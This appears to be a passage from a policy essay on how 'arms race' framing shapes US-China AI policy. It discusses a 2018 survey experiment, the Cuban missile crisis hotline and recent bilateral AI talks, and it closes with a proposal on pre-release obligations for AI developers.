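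All the participants then rated how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The other was to work hard with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if America had to give up some advantages. People who had read that a race could lead to war supported cooperation significantly more than investment. But across the whole survey, support for one policy was almost unrelated to support for the other (the correlation was −0.05).

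In this experiment, people who read about a race could still support both competing and cooperating, and reading about its dangers moved opinion towards cooperation. But the control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought without reading about one. The participants were also surveyed in 2018, immediately after reading a short text, and were not people who negotiate with China.

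Race language could even lead rivals to negotiate by making the danger clear. The Cuban missile crisis prompted the United States and the Soviet Union to set up their hotline in this way, although it took a near-disaster as well as an arms race. The September talks followed months of AI incidents and public warnings, and either could have prompted the two countries to negotiate. But they held the first AI dialogue within trade talks on tariffs and minerals, so the desire for a trade deal may explain the timing better than fear of AI does.

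The evidence is strongest that race framing gives opponents of regulation a useful argument, and that Trump accepts it. The evidence is much weaker that better wording would have produced stronger laws or a treaty. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published by Caixin in November 2026, Abiri proposes that the next round of US-China talks take up a more demanding subject, namely what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that could delay both American and Chinese models, so each government would have to decide how much it valued a few weeks of its lead or of its effort to catch up.
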